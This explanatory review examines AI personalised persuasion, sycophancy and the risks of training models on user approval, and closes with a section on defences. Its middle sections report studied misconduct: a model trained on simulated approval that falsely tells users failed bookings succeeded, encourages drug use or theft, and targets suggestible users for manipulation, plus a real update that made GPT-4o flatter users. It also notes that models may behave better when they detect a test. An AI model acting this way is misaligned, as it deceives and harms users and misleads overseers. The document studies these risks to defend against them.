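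*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages matched to people's psychological traits influenced their attitudes and intentions. But *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. A model that can predict which message will change a person's stated opinions or intentions may therefore not be able to predict which one will get them to act.

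### Why the gains are small

The effect of a message on Ruth can be split into two parts, its general strength and how well it fits her in particular. Suppose a model has 12 equally strong messages and picks the one it predicts will fit her best. If their real fit varies with a standard deviation of s points, and predicted and real fit have a correlation of r, then

average gain from personalisation = 1.63 × r × s.

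With s = 2 and r = 0.2, the gain is about 0.65 points, compared with 3.3 points for a perfect predictor. These inputs are invented, but 0.2 is roughly the cross-person correlation that digital twins achieved on new questions. The twins only had to predict people's answers, not how a message would change those answers.

A small gain could therefore mean that models are bad at predicting fit (low r) or that roughly the same messages work on everyone (low s). The difference matters for safety because better predictors could make personalised persuasion several times as effective if r is low, whereas even a perfect model of Ruth would add little if s is low. Salvi and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether different groups respond differently to the same message, and existing experiments don't settle it.

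Even without a stored profile, a model can get information about a person from the conversation. In an example from *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of personalised persuasion, a client mentions being a "lab tech", and the model responds by separating metaphor from reality. The reward model used by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues could also use what the person had said so far. The 0.43 points therefore measure what a profile adds beyond the conversation, and may understate the value of knowing the person.

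*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) found that personalisation did not make people feel closer to a model or accept more impossible suggestions from it, even over repeated conversations. The 992 participants discussed their relationships with the model on five consecutive days. The model had either summaries of the earlier conversations, a profile based on a long survey, or no personal information.

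People whose model remembered earlier conversations accepted plausible suggestions slightly more often, by 0.17 standard deviations, but this result was exploratory and could easily be due to chance. After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing to follow the model's advice than the group without personalisation. At that point one of the two personalised models had no earlier conversations to draw on, so its instructions to personalise may have put people off.

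### Training on users' approval

Unlike the studies above, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on its users' approval, though the users were simulated. They talked to a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and rated each conversation positive or negative. Training then made the model more likely to give the kinds of replies that won approval, and the cycle repeated.

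Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal and who rewarded encouragement. When only 2% of users rewarded it, the model learned to recognise and manipulate them while giving the others appropriate advice.

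The model had learned to recognise a type of person and didn't need a long record of any individual. But the simulation made this easy. Another model wrote the users' backgrounds, with instructions to imply that some users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that others made their own decisions. The simulated ratings followed different rules for the two groups, so the clues in the text matched the ratings by design.

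Real clues would have to be very strong to make such targeting pay. Suppose harmful encouragement wins approval from 90% of suggestible users and 10% of others, while honest advice wins approval from 30% and 80%. If p is the probability that a user is suggestible, encouragement wins more approval when

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) > 0.3p + 0.8(1 − p),

which means p must be above about 54%. If only 2% of users are suggestible, a clue has to be about 57 times as common among them as among everyone else to raise p that far. A description that all but calls someone gullible might meet this standard, but an ordinary chat history may not. Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated ratings don't represent users in general, but argue that such ratings are plausible for a small minority, which is all that targeting requires.

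Part of this pattern appeared in ChatGPT after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then its main model, on April 25, 2025. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept such behaviour in check. The company's usual tests and a small user trial had given good results, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

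The incident confirms that training on users' approval can make a deployed model too agreeable, and that standard tests can miss it. Williams and colleagues had already found that their manipulative models often scored no worse on tests for sycophancy and toxicity than before training. But OpenAI described a general change in behaviour, not a model that singled out suggestible users. It said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the problem worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of this happening broadly.

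### How far do answers shift with the user?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users, praise them or take their side when it shouldn't. It requires very little knowledge of the person, because users often state their views.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek with 1,000 personal conflicts from Reddit. They presented each conflict twice, once from each side, and asked whether the person telling the story was at fault. A model counted as morally sycophantic if it told both sides they were not at fault. DeepSeek did this for 82.3% of the conflicts through the developer API and 43% in the consumer app.

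Part of that 82.3% may be leniency. A model that never blames anybody would score 100% on this test without adapting its answers to the user. Asking about the same conflicts in the third person would show how much of the score depends on who is asking.

DeepSeek's drop in the app was an exception. Overall, the four models were more sycophantic in their apps than through the programming interface, including by validating users and softening criticism more readily. In one comparison, the odds of a sycophantic answer were 7.6 times as high in the app. Since 96% of 113 earlier studies had tested models mainly through the programming interface, their results may understate the sycophancy that ordinary users encounter.

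Klem and Peters review earlier work, including a study in which some models matched users' views, such as their politics, in more than 90% of cases. Another study found that sycophancy varied with the user's demographics and was especially high for Hispanic personas. But researchers measure sycophancy in very different ways, and two well-known tests rank the same models in opposite orders, so no single figure measures how much answers change with the user.

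### Defences

Limiting the personal data a model stores would probably do little against ordinary persuasion, since the profiles in the largest experiment added less than half a point. It might do more against the targeting in the simulation by Williams and colleagues, where the model relied on clues in users' backgrounds and would otherwise have had only the current message to go on. But the model would also lose information it could use to help, and a user could still reveal a weakness in the conversation.

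A developer can also test a model with judges whose verdicts weren't used to train it. Suppose training on Ruth's verdicts raises her approval from 60% to 80%, but Samir's only from 60% to 64%. Four fifths of the improvement is then specific to Ruth. The model may be exploiting her errors or suiting her tastes, and Samir's verdicts can't show which. They also can't show whether the model exploits errors that he and Ruth share. Where correct answers exist, as in the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a developer can use them to detect this.

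The new judges are useful only if they are kept out of training. When Williams and colleagues used LLM judges to remove problematic conversations from the training data, the model became less harmful in some settings but learned subtler manipulation in others. Mixing in ordinary safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

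A developer can test this more directly by asking the same question many times and changing only what the model knows about the user. For a question whose right answer doesn't depend on the user, such as whether a proof is valid, any consistent difference in the answers is a warning sign. The two-sided conflicts that Klem and Peters used are a version of this test. The test is less useful for questions like the necklace one, where the best answer may differ from person to person.

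Testers need to include suggestible users deliberately. If 2% of users are suggestible, a random sample of 100 will usually contain only one or two of them, and 13% of the time it will contain none. The user profiles also have to be realistic, because models sometimes reason about whether they are being graded and might behave better in an obvious test.

Other defences target persuasion in general. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that models could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. Telling the model to give only accurate information sharply reduced its ability to promote them, and corrections afterwards reversed the increase in belief. Such an instruction looks more promising than relying on people to spot false claims, but it works only if the model follows it, and a model with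 a strong incentive to win approval may not.

Evidence is mixed on whether limiting the length of replies makes models less persuasive. In experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, holding models to human length and speed reduced their persuasive effect by about 4 points. But in *Just the Facts*, conversations about half as long were no less persuasive, perhaps because the model still made two thirds as many claims. Limiting claims might work better than limiting words, and would also give Ruth a better chance of checking them.

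Warnings seem to reduce persuasion only if they give people a reason to distrust the model. Telling people that the AI would try to persuade them had no detectable effect, but in DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), telling them that the model was biased against their political party reduced persuasion by 28%. The model in that experiment was correcting misconceptions about economic policy, so the warning made people less likely to accept accurate information.
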